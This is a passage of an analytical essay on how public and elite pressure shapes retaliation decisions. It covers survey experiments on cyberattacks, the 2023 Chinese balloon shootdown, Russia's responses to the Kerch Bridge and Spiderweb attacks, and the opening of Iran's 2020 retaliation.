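In these games, the loss of a crewed aircraft always meant four deaths, so they could not separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of the aircraft having a crew. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers and varied whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. On a five-point scale from no action to a limited airstrike, officers chose harsher responses for a crewed aircraft than for a drone even when the pilot was rescued, so putting Americans in danger seems to matter even if nobody dies.

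The participants were planners advising a commander, with no voters or party rivals to consider, so the games are better evidence about military advice than about domestic pressure. They also leave out how an attacker decides whether to strike. In a further wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders who expect no retaliation may be more willing to shoot down drones. Lin-Greenberg (2025) therefore argues in *The Remote Revolution* that drones make clashes more frequent but less likely to escalate. Expecting no retaliation might also tempt a government to strike nearly unstaffed data centers.

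### Deaths, computers and doubt

Researchers use public opinion surveys to try to separate the effects of three factors that usually occur together in a cyberattack: whether anyone died, whether the attacker used a computer or a bomb, and how sure the government is about who did it.

In a 2019 study by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, respondents were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects, according to the literature review in Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), *Responding to Uncertainty*. In an article on whether the United States could credibly threaten nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, Kreps and Schneider warned that the public's hesitation would make the threat hard to believe.

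Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, tested deaths and means together. In October 2018 they showed realistic television news reports to people in the United States, Britain and Israel. In some versions an attack derailed a train and killed seven passengers. In others it stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. The attackers used either computers or conventional means. Respondents then rated their support for cyber and missile strikes in return, from 1 to 6. The average ratings were:

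| Attack | Seven deaths | Theft only |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 3.42 | 3.23 |
| Cyber | 3.26 | 3.02 |

After adjusting for respondents' backgrounds, support was 0.21 points lower when the attack killed no one and 0.19 points lower when it was a cyberattack rather than a conventional one. These effects are small; by comparison, one step to the right on a seven-point scale of political views raised support by about 0.25 points. After the deadly conventional attack, support averaged 4.23 among Israelis and 2.80 among Britons. Among Americans, none of the differences between attacks was large enough to rule out chance.

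Shandler and colleagues conclude that a cyberattack has to kill before it provokes as much demand for retaliation as a conventional one. But deaths raised average support by similar amounts for both kinds of attack, which suggests a more gradual pattern. Their experiment also cannot show where opinion turns, because it compares seven deaths with none. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans favored harsher responses as deaths and economic damage rose. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) quotes the conclusion that there is "no bright line" between severe and less severe attacks. If that is right, the sharp line at one American death in 2019 came more from the government's warnings than from public opinion.

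Hedgecock and Sukin varied the means, effects and timing of an attack and the certainty of attribution, and found strong support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack. Support depended most on covertness, by which they mean how certain the attribution was and how long it took.

In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) tested the effect of doubt about who was behind a cyberattack by asking 2,025 Americans to choose between pairs of scenarios. For example, intelligence agencies might be 70 percent sure that China was responsible in one scenario and 40 percent sure that Britain was in the other (Georgia Tech, *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks*, 2024). Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but respondents gave allies the benefit of the doubt more readily than rivals. Deniability may therefore protect a rival less than it would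 an ally.

### Why a real crisis may go differently

Shandler and colleagues unexpectedly found that a control group that had seen no news report supported retaliation at 3.33, nearly as strongly as people who had watched a report of the deadly conventional attack. A follow-up with 737 people found that respondents who were given no details had imagined an attack with many deaths. A poll about "a major cyberattack" may therefore measure reactions to deaths that the pollster never mentioned.

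Answers also depend on the options respondents are given. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes an online experiment with 800 people in which 52 percent chose to de-escalate in a cyber crisis, 30 percent chose mild diplomatic or economic pressure, and 18 percent chose to escalate. A respondent who likes the idea of hitting back may prefer sanctions when they are an option.

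Hedgecock and Sukin also polled Americans about a real attack, the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies got into government and company networks through a software update. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports that 25 percent of men and 13 percent of women favored a physical attack on Russia. Half of the women preferred sanctions. The question was still partly hypothetical, because no one was preparing to go to war over the hack.

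Surveys may underestimate anger because respondents to a hypothetical attack don't see funerals, and because opinion can harden over months, as it did during the Iran hostage crisis. They may also overestimate it because respondents seldom hear an opposing politician dispute the evidence or a general predict 150 deaths. The samples here come from democracies, mostly the United States, and would be a poor guide to Iranian or Chinese opinion.

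Most of these studies also measure support for retaliation, but the domestic cost of restraint, D, depends on whether people would turn against a leader who refused to retaliate. A quarter of American men could favor attacking Russia over SolarWinds, for example, without any of them changing their vote when no attack came.

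## The Chinese balloon over the United States, 2023

The Chinese balloon that drifted across the United States in early 2023 destroyed nothing, unlike Iran's 2019 shootdown of the Global Hawk, which killed nobody but destroyed an American aircraft. The balloon was an intrusion rather than an attack, and shooting it down was closer to removing a trespasser than to retaliating. But officials knew about the balloon for five days before the public did, so one can compare what they intended in private with what they did under public pressure.

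### Five days out of public view

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, detected the balloon near Alaska on January 28. According to CNN (2023), officers thought it unimportant because they had often seen such balloons. The balloon crossed Canada and re-entered the United States on January 31. That day General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, told President Joe Biden that it was over Montana, where the Air Force keeps nuclear missiles.

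Officials later said that Biden leaned toward shooting the balloon down and asked for options. On Wednesday he told his commanders to shoot it down as soon as they thought it viable. Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin advised him to wait because falling debris could hurt people.

If Biden's account is right, he gave the order to shoot down the balloon a day before the public knew about it, but he told reporters this only on Saturday, after it was down. Fortune (2023) reported that a senior defense official had said on Thursday that the Pentagon recommended against shooting. Business Standard, writing while the balloon was still in the air, reported that Biden had argued for shooting it down and then decided to let it continue. The accounts agree that, before the public had heard of the balloon, Biden already wanted it destroyed. It is less clear whether he had by then decided to shoot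 it down over the Atlantic.

The White House also wanted to keep the balloon quiet. Secretary of State Antony Blinken was about to leave for Beijing on the first such visit in five years. Trump administration officials later told Fox News about State Department records of private talks with Chinese diplomats on February 1. By their account, Blinken said that disclosure could have "profound implications for our relationship", and another American official warned that a slow solution would make disclosure more likely. Blinken's spokesperson replied that the secretary had "advocated strongly" for telling the public. Fox's sources had a political interest in embarrassing their predecessors, but the talks they describe resemble the tacit cooperation between rivals in Carson's theory of secrecy.

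Officials could not keep the balloon secret for long, because it was enormous and the sky was clear. On Wednesday the authorities grounded flights around Billings, Montana, and a resident filmed a white orb overhead. On Thursday the Billings Gazette published a photograph. One official told CNN that "people were just going to see the damn thing". That afternoon the Pentagon gave reporters less than an hour's notice of a briefing on a "national security issue", according to the Washington Examiner's *China expresses surprise as ‘spy balloon’ floating over Montana casts shadow* (2023).

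### What the sighting changed

Blinken's trip to Beijing stayed on schedule during the five days the balloon was kept secret. He postponed it on Friday, about a day after the news became public and hours before his flight. The official reason was that the balloon would have crowded out everything else on the agenda. Business Standard's sources said officials expected too little from the talks to justify the political damage at home. Officials also worried about how it would look if the balloon fell and injured someone while Blinken was in Beijing.

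Some critics, including a writer in National Review, suggested that officials had canceled the trip because of the press coverage rather than the balloon itself. That overstates it a little, since Fox reported that American officials had already told China on Wednesday that the balloon could complicate the visit. But they postponed the trip only after the photographs appeared, and the reported reasons were largely about appearances at home. The postponement is the clearest case in the episode of visibility changing policy.

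Former President Donald Trump and other Republicans demanded that Biden destroy the balloon at once, but he waited two more days, until it had crossed the coast. On February 4 an F-22 fighter shot it down with one missile about six miles off South Carolina.

In the earlier condition for retaliation (V + D > C), the cost C of shooting the balloon down over the sea was small, because it had no crew and nobody was underneath. The value V was considerable, since the Navy could recover the equipment, so Biden had reason to shoot even if D, the domestic cost of restraint, was zero. Over Montana, C included the risk of killing Americans, which the outcry did not outweigh. Publicity would have made it very hard for Biden to let the balloon go, but he probably never meant to.

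The United States did not shoot down at least four earlier Chinese balloons. The Pentagon's press secretary said, according to PBS, that analysts had not identified them as Chinese until afterward, which would mean that nobody had decided to spare them. But an official quoted by CNN said that the government had "seen them and monitored them" and had briefed Congress. If some commanders did know, they tolerated balloons that the public had not seen, but those flights were also shorter, which may explain the restraint.

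### Debris, intelligence and anger in Congress

At a Senate Appropriations Committee hearing on February 9, four defense officials explained the delay in shooting down the balloon (*The People's Republic of China's High Altitude Surveillance Efforts*, 2023). Lieutenant General Douglas Sims said planners had rated the risk of Chinese intelligence collection low to moderate and the risk to people on the ground moderate to significant. The balloon was 200 feet tall, and its wreckage might have fallen across an area 20 miles by 20 miles. Because the military knew where the balloon was, it could cover equipment and hold back sensitive communications along the route.

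Waiting also gave the United States time to study the balloon in flight and improved its chances of recovering the wreckage. The seabed off the Aleutian Islands drops quickly from about 150 feet to more than 18,000. Fortune (2023) reported that much of the wreckage off South Carolina lay in about 50 feet of water.

Senators of both parties were unconvinced. Susan Collins, a Republican, could not believe that there had been no safe opportunity in a week to shoot the balloon down. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska said she was "so angry" and that China would conclude it could fly freely over her state. Jon Tester, a Democrat from Montana, said, "I don't want a damn balloon going across the United States." Sims warned that if the United States set a precedent of shooting quickly, other countries might apply it to American aircraft.

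Some of the anger arose because people could see the balloon. Sims thought it gave China very little that its satellites could not, and satellites pass over Montana without causing an outcry. In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Condemning the Chinese Communist Party's Use of a High-Altitude Surveillance Balloon* (2023), Republican Michael McCaul said he had never known an adversary's reconnaissance aircraft that you could see from the ground "with your own eyes". Ann Wagner of Missouri had watched it from the suburbs of St. Louis while horrified friends and relatives called her.

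The House condemned China that day by 419 votes to 0, according to CBS News' *House unanimously passes resolution condemning China for use of spy balloon*. Republican leaders had first planned a resolution attacking Biden. Three of their committee chairmen talked them out of it, according to the newsletter Wake Up To Politics, which cited The New York Times. The final text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 104* (2023), says the country should act "promptly and decisively" against such craft and asks for briefings, but imposes no penalty on China. Democrat Brad Sherman used the debate to propose weapons sales to Taiwan and tariffs if China retaliated, but the resolution included neither. The unanimous vote is good evidence that members did not want to look soft on China, but not that they wanted a confrontation.

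### Did voters punish Biden?

In polls, Americans supported shooting down the balloon more than they supported Biden's handling of it. In a YouGov survey for The Economist, 79 percent called the shootdown the right decision and 7 percent called it the wrong one, while 55 percent approved of waiting until the balloon was over open water. Quinnipiac University (2023) found that 42 percent approved of Biden's handling of the balloon and 45 percent disapproved. In a Fox News poll, 46 percent approved and 49 percent disapproved.

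Biden's overall approval did not measurably fall after he took a week to shoot down the balloon, two days of it in public view. In Quinnipiac's polls, his approval rose from 36 percent in January to 40 in February, returning to its December level. AP-NORC's *Approval of Biden's foreign policy performance remains stable* (2023) put it at 45 percent, up from 41. Biden also gave his State of the Union address that month, so these small gains may be unrelated to the balloon. Pollsters asked after he had shot it down, so they could not measure what would have happened if it had flown home.

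### Three more objects

At the February 9 hearing, Sims told senators that Americans "think before we shoot". The next day an F-22 destroyed an unidentified object the size of a small car off northern Alaska, one day after NORAD detected it. On February 11 another F-22 shot down an object over Yukon with the Canadian government's approval, and on February 12 an F-16 shot down a third over Lake Huron. Biden said on February 16 that the three objects most likely belonged to private companies, hobbyists or research institutions.

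The United States had practical reasons for treating these objects differently. After the Chinese balloon, NORAD adjusted its radars to pick up slower and smaller objects, so it was bound to find more of them. They also flew lower. In Rev's *Pentagon holds briefing after downing flying object over Alaska Transcript* (2023), the Pentagon said the first was a concern because it flew at 40,000 feet, where it could endanger airliners. The Chinese balloon had flown well above airliners, at about 60,000 feet.

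Better radar explains why the military found the objects, but not why it fired before identifying them. At the hearing, officials had said that ice and freezing water near Alaska would make recovery dangerous. A day later the military fired over the Beaufort Sea anyway, and searchers never recovered the debris. The risk to airliners may have been reason enough to fire, but the timing, right after senators had complained about Alaska, strongly suggests that the government had become less willing to be seen waiting. Biden then ordered his advisers to write "sharper rules" for shooting at unknown objects, so the existing rules had evidently not settled when to fire.

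Domestic pressure may have affected the four shootdowns to different degrees. Biden resisted demands to shoot down the Chinese balloon immediately, but anger about it probably made officials quicker to use force against the three small objects, which were harmless and were not foreign military aircraft.

### China's regret and its protest

China also had a domestic audience, and after February 4 it had lost an aircraft. Its first reaction, before the loss, was conciliatory. It asked the United States not to hype the matter, then said on February 3 that it was "regretful" and that a civilian research balloon had blown off course.

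China's tone changed after the shootdown. Boise State Public Radio's *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (2023) reported that China called the shootdown an "overreaction" and lodged a formal complaint at the US embassy. Immediately after the missile hit, Austin asked to speak with Defense Minister Wei Fenghe. Wei refused, and Radio Free Asia's *China’s defense minister snubs US counterpart over balloon shooting* (2023) notes that his ministry took nearly a week to explain why. The ministry said the United States had not created a "proper atmosphere" for talks. AFP's *China confirms it refused US call over 'irresponsible' balloon shootdown* (2023) reports that the ministry also reserved the right to use "necessary means".

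China then took only mild measures. On February 16 it sanctioned Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-22, and a subsidiary of Raytheon, the company that makes the missile the F-22 fired. China cited arms sales to Taiwan, so the sanctions were not openly a reply to the shootdown, and neither company sold weapons to China.

Censors did not suppress discussion of the balloon. Chinese social media users joked about "the Wandering Balloon", after a popular science-fiction film. On February 12 maritime authorities in Shandong province announced that China was preparing to shoot down an unidentified object off its own coast. The news became a top trending topic, but state media gave no update the next day. The story may have suited officials by suggesting that China faced intrusions too. Under censorship, online posts are an uncertain guide to public opinion.

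Chinese leaders had little reason to do more. Nobody had died, whereas three people died in Belgrade and one in the EP-3 collision. They had also told their public that the balloon was a stray civilian craft, and a long quarrel would have drawn attention to its equipment. The American government was already claiming, PBS reported, that the balloon carried gear for intercepting signals and belonged to a military program that had targeted more than 40 countries. Syria, too, had reason to avoid drawing attention to its reactor.

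### What the balloon had collected

In April NBC News reported that the balloon had gathered intelligence from several military sites, according to Straight Arrow News' *Officials*. But on June 29 the Pentagon's spokesman said in Army Times (2023) that the balloon had not collected anything while crossing the country, and he gave some credit to American countermeasures. Officials had earlier said that it sent no data to China. *Chinese Spy Balloon Used US Internet Provider to Navigate America, Report Says* (2023) later described messages between the balloon and China through an American internet company. Officials said these were mainly for navigation, so they do not contradict the Pentagon.

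American officials also came to believe that winds had blown the balloon away from a course toward Guam and Hawaii, and that China's leaders had not known. It was still a spy balloon, but the officials' account casts doubt on the belief McCaul had expressed to the House, that China was testing Biden. Press reports that the balloon might have strayed appeared within a week of his speech, after Blinken had postponed his trip.

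Blinken traveled to Beijing in June, more than four months late. Some contact had continued, and he had met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Munich two weeks after the shootdown. But the two governments had only recently resumed most of their talks, which China had cut off in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The U.S. Institute of Peace (2023) saw the postponed trip as a chance to resume cooperation and show that both sides wanted to manage their tensions.

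## Russia after the Kerch Bridge and bomber-base attacks

Unlike the United States and China when the balloon crossed Montana, Russia and Ukraine were already at war. Russia had invaded in February 2022 and was bombing Ukrainian cities, so President Vladimir Putin could answer a humiliating attack without starting a war. This made retaliation easier, but also hard to recognize, because Russia might have carried out a strike it called revenge even without the attack.

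### The Kerch Bridge and the barrage of October 10

The Kerch Bridge, also called the Crimean Bridge, links Russia to Crimea, which Russia annexed from Ukraine in 2014. Putin opened its road in 2018 by driving a truck across it. On October 8, 2022, the day after his seventieth birthday, an explosion brought down part of the road and set fire to fuel tanks on a passing train. Russian investigators blamed a truck bomb. ACLED (2022), which collects data on political violence, put the reported death toll at four.

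The Kremlin's first reaction was subdued. Putin ordered a commission to investigate the "emergency", and his officials accused nobody. Stepanenko, Bailey and colleagues noted in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 8* that the Defense Ministry had said nothing and that the Kremlin had reportedly told the media how to play down the damage. They write for the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that publishes daily reports on the war and sympathizes with Ukraine.

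Milbloggers, the pro-war commentators who criticize the conduct of the war on Telegram, were furious. One warned that a failure by Putin to retaliate "will be mistaken for the weakness of the president himself." According to Stepanenko and colleagues, nationalists had not criticized Putin so directly before. The television host Vladimir Solovyov demanded a campaign against Ukraine's infrastructure. The bloggers also wanted one, but did not call for the use of nuclear weapons.

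That day the government put General Sergey Surovikin in charge of the whole invasion force. The appointment pleased two of the army's loudest critics, the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov and Yevgeny Prigozhin, who owned the Wagner mercenary group. A week earlier, Kadyrov had attacked the Defense Ministry for retreating from the Ukrainian town of Lyman.

On October 9 Putin accused Ukraine's secret services of terrorism. The next morning Russia attacked more than 20 cities, killing 19 people. Ukraine's General Staff counted at least 84 cruise missiles and 24 drones, and said it had shot down 43 missiles and 13 drones. Meduza's *Putin and Russian Defense Ministry satisfied with missile strikes on Ukraine's civilians* (2022) reports that Putin called the barrage an answer to the bridge explosion and said the Defense Ministry had suggested it. Kadyrov said he was completely satisfied with the war,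 according to Caucasian Knot's *Kadyrov approves massive missile strikes on Ukraine* (2022).

### Did hardliners force the barrage?

Russia may have started preparing its mass strikes on Ukraine before the Kerch Bridge explosion, although their timing makes them look like a response to it. Hunder's *Ukraine says Russia had been preparing attacks since start of October* quotes Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that Russian forces received orders on October 2 and 3 to prepare massive strikes on civilian infrastructure. Ukraine had an obvious interest in saying so, but The Kyiv Independent's *White House* reports that the White House spokesman John Kirby also thought Russia had probably planned the attack for some time, though he allowed that the explosion might have sped it up. Hird, Barros and colleagues, in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 11*, say that Surovikin, Russia's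 new commander in Ukraine, could not have planned such an operation on the day he was appointed.

The order to prepare strikes did not commit Russia to launching them, and the explosion may well have determined when they began. The explosion explains less about the scale and length of the campaign that followed. Russia fired nearly 30 more cruise missiles on October 11 and kept attacking Ukraine's power grid through the winter.

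If the Ukrainian account is right and the orders came before the bridge attack, the attack didn't prompt the plan, but pressure from hardliners still could have. Nationalists were already angry because Ukrainian troops had routed the Russian army in the Kharkiv region in September and retaken Lyman on October 1. In *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 10*, Stepanenko, Barros and colleagues suggest that Putin may have planned the barrage to draw attention away from these defeats.

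There is no sign that Putin would have preferred restraint. In terms of the earlier condition (V + D > C), the cost of Ukraine's response (C) was low because Ukraine had few long-range weapons in 2022, and Russian commanders evidently saw military value (V) in cutting off Ukraine's electricity. The barrage may have been worth it to Putin even if restraint had no domestic cost (D). Hardliners probably affected its timing and the way he presented it more than the decision itself.

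The nationalists also got only part of what they wanted. Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu, whom they blamed for the defeats, kept his job. Putin said that future responses would match the scale of the threat, which Stepanenko and colleagues interpret partly as a warning to nationalists not to expect a barrage every day. Kadyrov was satisfied for about two weeks. Meduza's *Kadyrov calls military's response to shelling on Russian territory weak* (2022) reports that by October 25 he was complaining again and wanted Ukrainian cities wiped "from the face of the earth."

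### Spiderweb

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russia's bombers with small drones smuggled into the country. Its agents had parked trucks near the air bases. The trucks' roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out. Ukraine said the operation, called Spiderweb, used 117 drones and struck four bases, one of them in Siberia. A truck near a fifth base caught fire before launching any drones. Russia uses the bombers to fire cruise missiles at Ukraine and as part of its nuclear deterrent.

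*Russo Ukrainian War June 01 2025 Update* (Gibson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) gives Ukraine's claims about the damage from the bomber-base attacks. Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) gives a much lower American figure, and Arab News' *Ukrainian attack damaged 10% of Russia's strategic bombers, Germany says* gives a German one. Reuters' *Russia says it will repair bombers damaged by Ukraine's drones* (2025) quotes a Russian deputy foreign minister's account.

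| Who made the estimate | Losses |
|---|---|
| Ukraine | 41 aircraft struck, including 34 percent of Russia's cruise missile carriers |
| US officials | Up to 20 aircraft hit, about 10 of them destroyed |
| A German general | 10 percent of the long-range bomber fleet damaged |
| Russia | Aircraft damaged, none destroyed |

The Defense Ministry admitted on the day of the Spiderweb attack that several aircraft had caught fire. After that, the Kremlin focused on the collapse of two railway bridges in western Russia the night before, in which at least seven civilians died. Russian officials blamed Ukraine. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 4, 2025* (2025) describes the Kremlin as "fixating" on the derailments to portray Ukraine as an illegitimate negotiating partner. It was also easier to express public anger about the passengers' deaths than about the bombers, because the bomber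 losses raised the question of who had left the aircraft unprotected.

After the bomber-base attack, Russian nationalists asked why the government had failed to prevent it. Andrei Gurulev, a retired general in parliament, blamed the special services for letting the trucks get so close. Milbloggers blamed the high command for parking irreplaceable aircraft in the open. Firing missiles at Kyiv does little to answer these complaints, because they concern the government's competence.

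Others wanted nuclear retaliation. The political scientist Sergei Markov argued in the newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets that an attack on strategic bombers gave Russia grounds to use nuclear weapons under its own doctrine. Many milbloggers, including some with links to the Kremlin, agreed and explicitly called for a nuclear strike. Russia Matters' *Russia in Review, May 30-June 6, 2025* (2025) acknowledges that the attack could theoretically meet the doctrine's criteria. Gibson and colleagues think such talk is mainly meant to frighten Western governments out of helping Ukraine. That is plausible for the bloggers who take guidance from the Kremlin, but others may have sincerely wanted a nuclear strike.

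On June 4 Putin spoke to President Donald Trump by telephone. Trump wrote afterward that Putin had said Russia would have to respond, according to StratNews Global. "Have to" suggests that Putin felt he had no choice, but a leader who wanted to strike would also say this to discourage objections.

On June 6 Russia launched 407 drones and 44 missiles, killing at least four people, and presented the attack as its response to Spiderweb and the railway bridges. On the night before Spiderweb it had launched 472 drones and seven missiles, its largest attack of the war up to then. The June 6 attack used fewer drones but many more missiles, which are scarcer and do more damage, so Russia may have deliberately hit harder. But Russia had also been increasing its attacks for weeks, and without the official explanation, few people could have identified the June 6 attack as a response.

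Ukraine attacked the Kerch Bridge again on June 3, and the authorities temporarily stopped traffic. When ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 3, 2025* (2025) appeared, neither the Russian government nor state media had responded to the attack. In 2022, a section of the road had fallen into the sea in plain view.

### The drones at Valdai

On December 29, 2025, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that Ukraine had sent 91 drones toward Putin's residence at Valdai, in the Novgorod region northwest of Moscow. Trump had met Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, in Florida the day before to discuss a peace settlement. Putin complained to Trump about the attack by telephone, while Ukraine denied that the attack had happened.

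The Moscow Times (2025) pointed out that it was odd for Lavrov to make the announcement, because the Defense Ministry or regional officials usually report drone attacks. It also noted that about half of the drones had come down hundreds of kilometers from the residence. According to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 30, 2025* (2025), people living nearby had not heard drones or air defenses, though they usually heard them even when Ukraine attacked targets much farther away.

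Russian officials first said they had no obligation to provide evidence, but then provided some. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian Defence Ministry provides evidence for alleged Ukrainian drone strike* (2025) describes footage of a wrecked drone and a general's claim that the drones' number and course proved a deliberate attack on the residence. He also said there had been no damage or casualties. The Defence Ministry later said it had decoded a drone's route and that the route ended at the residence, and it gave the material to the United States.

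The CIA concluded that Ukraine had not targeted Putin's residence. The Geopost's *US intelligence concludes there was no Ukrainian attempt to attack Putin residence* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the drones were heading for a military facility in the same region, which would account for the wreckage. The CIA's finding is more believable because it was unwelcome to a US president who was trying to reach a deal with Putin. Asia Times (2026) argued that hard evidence was emerging for Russia's claim, but it relied heavily on official Russian statements. The decoded route would be Russia's best evidence if independent experts could verify it, but for now the claim is probably false.

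The Kremlin said the attack on the residence had forced it to reassess its negotiating position. On the night of January 8, 2026, Russia fired an Oreshnik, a nuclear-capable ballistic missile, at the Lviv region in western Ukraine. The Defense Ministry called the strike a response to the attack.

Russia played down the real and embarrassing damage to the bridge in 2022 and to the bombers in 2025. But it publicized an attack at Valdai that had damaged nothing and that the neighbors had not noticed. There could have been no public outcry before Lavrov spoke, because the public did not know of an attack. A leader worried about looking weak would be unlikely to announce that enemy drones had almost reached his house. The announcement looks like a pretext, and it was aimed at Trump at least as much as at the Russian public.

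### Telling revenge from routine in 2026

By 2026 Russia was describing repeated mass strikes as retaliation. On May 22 Ukraine hit a building in Starobilsk, an occupied town in eastern Ukraine. Russia said the building was a college, while Ukraine said a military unit was using it. Russia fired more than 90 missiles and 600 drones on the night of May 23. The Public's *Russia is threatening 'systematic' strikes on Kyiv* argues that this operation must have taken weeks to plan. Russia attacked again on June 2, killing about 23 people, and again cited Starobilsk. Ukrinform's *ISW analyzes Putin’s goals behind June 2 mass strike on Ukraine* quotes ISW's judgment that Russia "would have very likely conducted these strikes anyway." A third large strike followed in the middle of June.

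The collapse of the Kerch Bridge that autumn is a better test. Early on November 17, 2026, Ukrainian missiles and drones brought down a span of the road, stopping vehicle traffic indefinitely. Two bloggers quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Russian milbloggers are furious about the Crimean Bridge attack* (2026) sounded more despairing than vengeful. One said the bridge was closed "until the end of the war." The other, with nearly 168,000 subscribers, complained that after almost five years of fighting the army could neither destroy Ukraine's forces nor reach the borders of the Donbas, the eastern region it had fought over from the start.

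The Kremlin's first response was again restrained. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, promised that the bridge would be rebuilt and would be even better. 24 Kanal's *Z-блогери більше не вірять у перемогу*, a Ukrainian report on the bloggers' loss of faith in victory, says that Russian members of parliament called for killing Ukraine's leaders and destroying Kyiv's river crossings. In the same report, the Russian opposition journalist Michael Nacke argues that Russia was already using all its conventional strength and had nothing left to escalate with.

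Putin did not comment until November 19, when he promised retaliation "much more painful" than the damage to the bridge, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows ‘Painful’ Retaliation to Crimean Bridge Attacks* (2026). He also said he had been considering a truce covering energy facilities and Black Sea shipping but would no longer negotiate (UA.News, *Putin threatened Ukraine with a painful response*). That night Russia launched what Zelensky called one of the biggest attacks of the war. It killed at least nine people and damaged three bridges in the capital, according to Fenbert's *3 Kyiv bridges struck in massive Russian aerial assault on Ukraine* (2026).

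The scale of the November 20 attack is weak evidence that it was retaliation, because Russia carried out mass strikes both before and after it. Vedomosti reported one on November 12, days before the bridge fell, and others followed on November 26 and December 1, the last of which killed five people in Kyiv. The choice of targets is stronger evidence. The Defense Ministry said the November 12 and 26 strikes targeted arms plants, energy facilities and an ammunition depot. For November 20 it also listed transport infrastructure in Kyiv, and the damage included bridges, three days after Russia lost part of the Kerch Bridge.

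Putin had also announced the reply in advance, and if he was serious about the truce, retaliating meant giving up something he wanted. These details make November 20 the most convincing example of retaliation among the Russian cases, but they don't show that he acted under pressure. Members of parliament had asked for strikes on Kyiv's crossings, but striking a bridge was the obvious answer to an attack on one, and cutting routes across the Dnipro is militarily useful.

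### How the Kremlin handles nationalist critics

Putin runs a personalist regime, in which other elites cannot readily remove him. He has nevertheless let military bloggers insult his generals for years, while liberals have gone to prison for criticizing the war. The bloggers raise money for equipment, keep supporters interested, and direct blame at the Defense Ministry rather than Putin. The government sometimes gives them what they ask for. Hird and colleagues thought it might have appointed Surovikin and launched the October barrage partly to repair the ministry's reputation among nationalists.

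The Kremlin also built closer ties with the bloggers. In late 2022 Putin put several war correspondents on a working group on mobilization, and in June 2023 he spent more than two hours answering questions from a group of them. A blogger with a seat on an official body and access to the front has more to lose by criticizing the president.

Prigozhin was a different sort of problem because he had his own army. In June 2023 the Defense Ministry ordered his fighters to sign contracts with it. In response, he seized the Russian army's headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column toward Moscow, but turned it back after a negotiated deal. He died in a plane crash two months later. Surovikin, whom Prigozhin had warmly praised, disappeared from public view after the mutiny and lost his command of the air force.

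Igor Girkin, a former intelligence officer who had led separatist fighters in eastern Ukraine in 2014, had only a Telegram channel. He had long accused the leadership of losing the war through incompetence. Police arrested him for extremism in July 2023, less than a month after the Wagner mutiny and days after he wrote that Russia could not survive another six years of Putin. A court sentenced him to four years in prison in January 2024.

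The arrests did not silence the bloggers, who could still complain bitterly about air defenses and generals in November 2026. The Kremlin seems to punish personal attacks on Putin and independent organization but tolerate demands for harsher strikes. This makes the demands a poor measure of D. Putin hears them constantly, grants some, and has imprisoned or outlived the men who might have turned them against him. Prigozhin, the one nationalist who marched on Moscow, did so over control of his troops and his feud with Shoigu, not over an unanswered Ukrainian attack.

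### The replies Russia did not make

Russia has not used nuclear weapons. Kadyrov called for them in 2022, and many milbloggers did in June 2025 after the bomber-base attack, which arguably met the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's doctrine. Putin responded with conventional missiles. A nuclear strike would have risked war with NATO and the loss of China's support, both far more dangerous to him than anything bloggers could do. The Oreshnik also allowed him to use a missile built to carry nuclear warheads without arming it with them.

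Putin has not openly attacked a NATO country in retaliation either, although Russian officials regularly hold NATO governments responsible for Ukraine's long-range strikes. Russian drones have entered NATO airspace, including about 20 that flew into Poland in September 2025. Russia denied targeting Poland, whereas a government that wanted credit at home for punishing NATO would have claimed the incursion as deliberate. When a Ukrainian naval drone entered Romanian waters in June 2026, Russian officials used the incident to portray Ukraine as the aggressor. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 8, 2026* (2026) attributes the drone's course to Russian jamming and predicts that Russia will use such incidents to escape blame for its own drones.

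## Iran's retaliation from 2020 to 2026

Russia was already bombing Ukraine, so Putin could describe almost any strike as revenge. Iran, by contrast, was not at war with the United States in January 2020, when the United States killed its best-known general. In June 2025 Iran was at war with Israel, but not with the United States until American bombers hit Iranian nuclear sites. After both American attacks, Iran fired missiles at an American base, gave some notice and killed no Americans. In February 2026 American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, and Iran began firing at Israel and several Gulf states within hours.

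### The funeral of Soleimani and the missiles at al-Asad

On January 3, 2020, an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani near Baghdad's airport, days after the United States bombed an Iraqi militia over the death of an American contractor. Soleimani commanded the foreign operations of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects Iran's clerical government and runs its missile program. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei promised "harsh revenge" the same day.

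Huge crowds followed Soleimani's coffin through several cities over the next few days. In Kerman, where he was to be buried, a crush killed at least 56 people. The government organized the processions, but their size suggests that much of the grief was genuine. Khamenei had promised to retaliate before the processions began, so the crowds did not cause his promise, but they made it harder to break.

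Early on January 8 Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq, most of them at al-Asad, which housed American troops. Iraq's prime minister said Iran had told him shortly after midnight that its response was starting and would hit only places where American forces were. US commanders had their own intelligence and had moved people and aircraft out of danger hours earlier.

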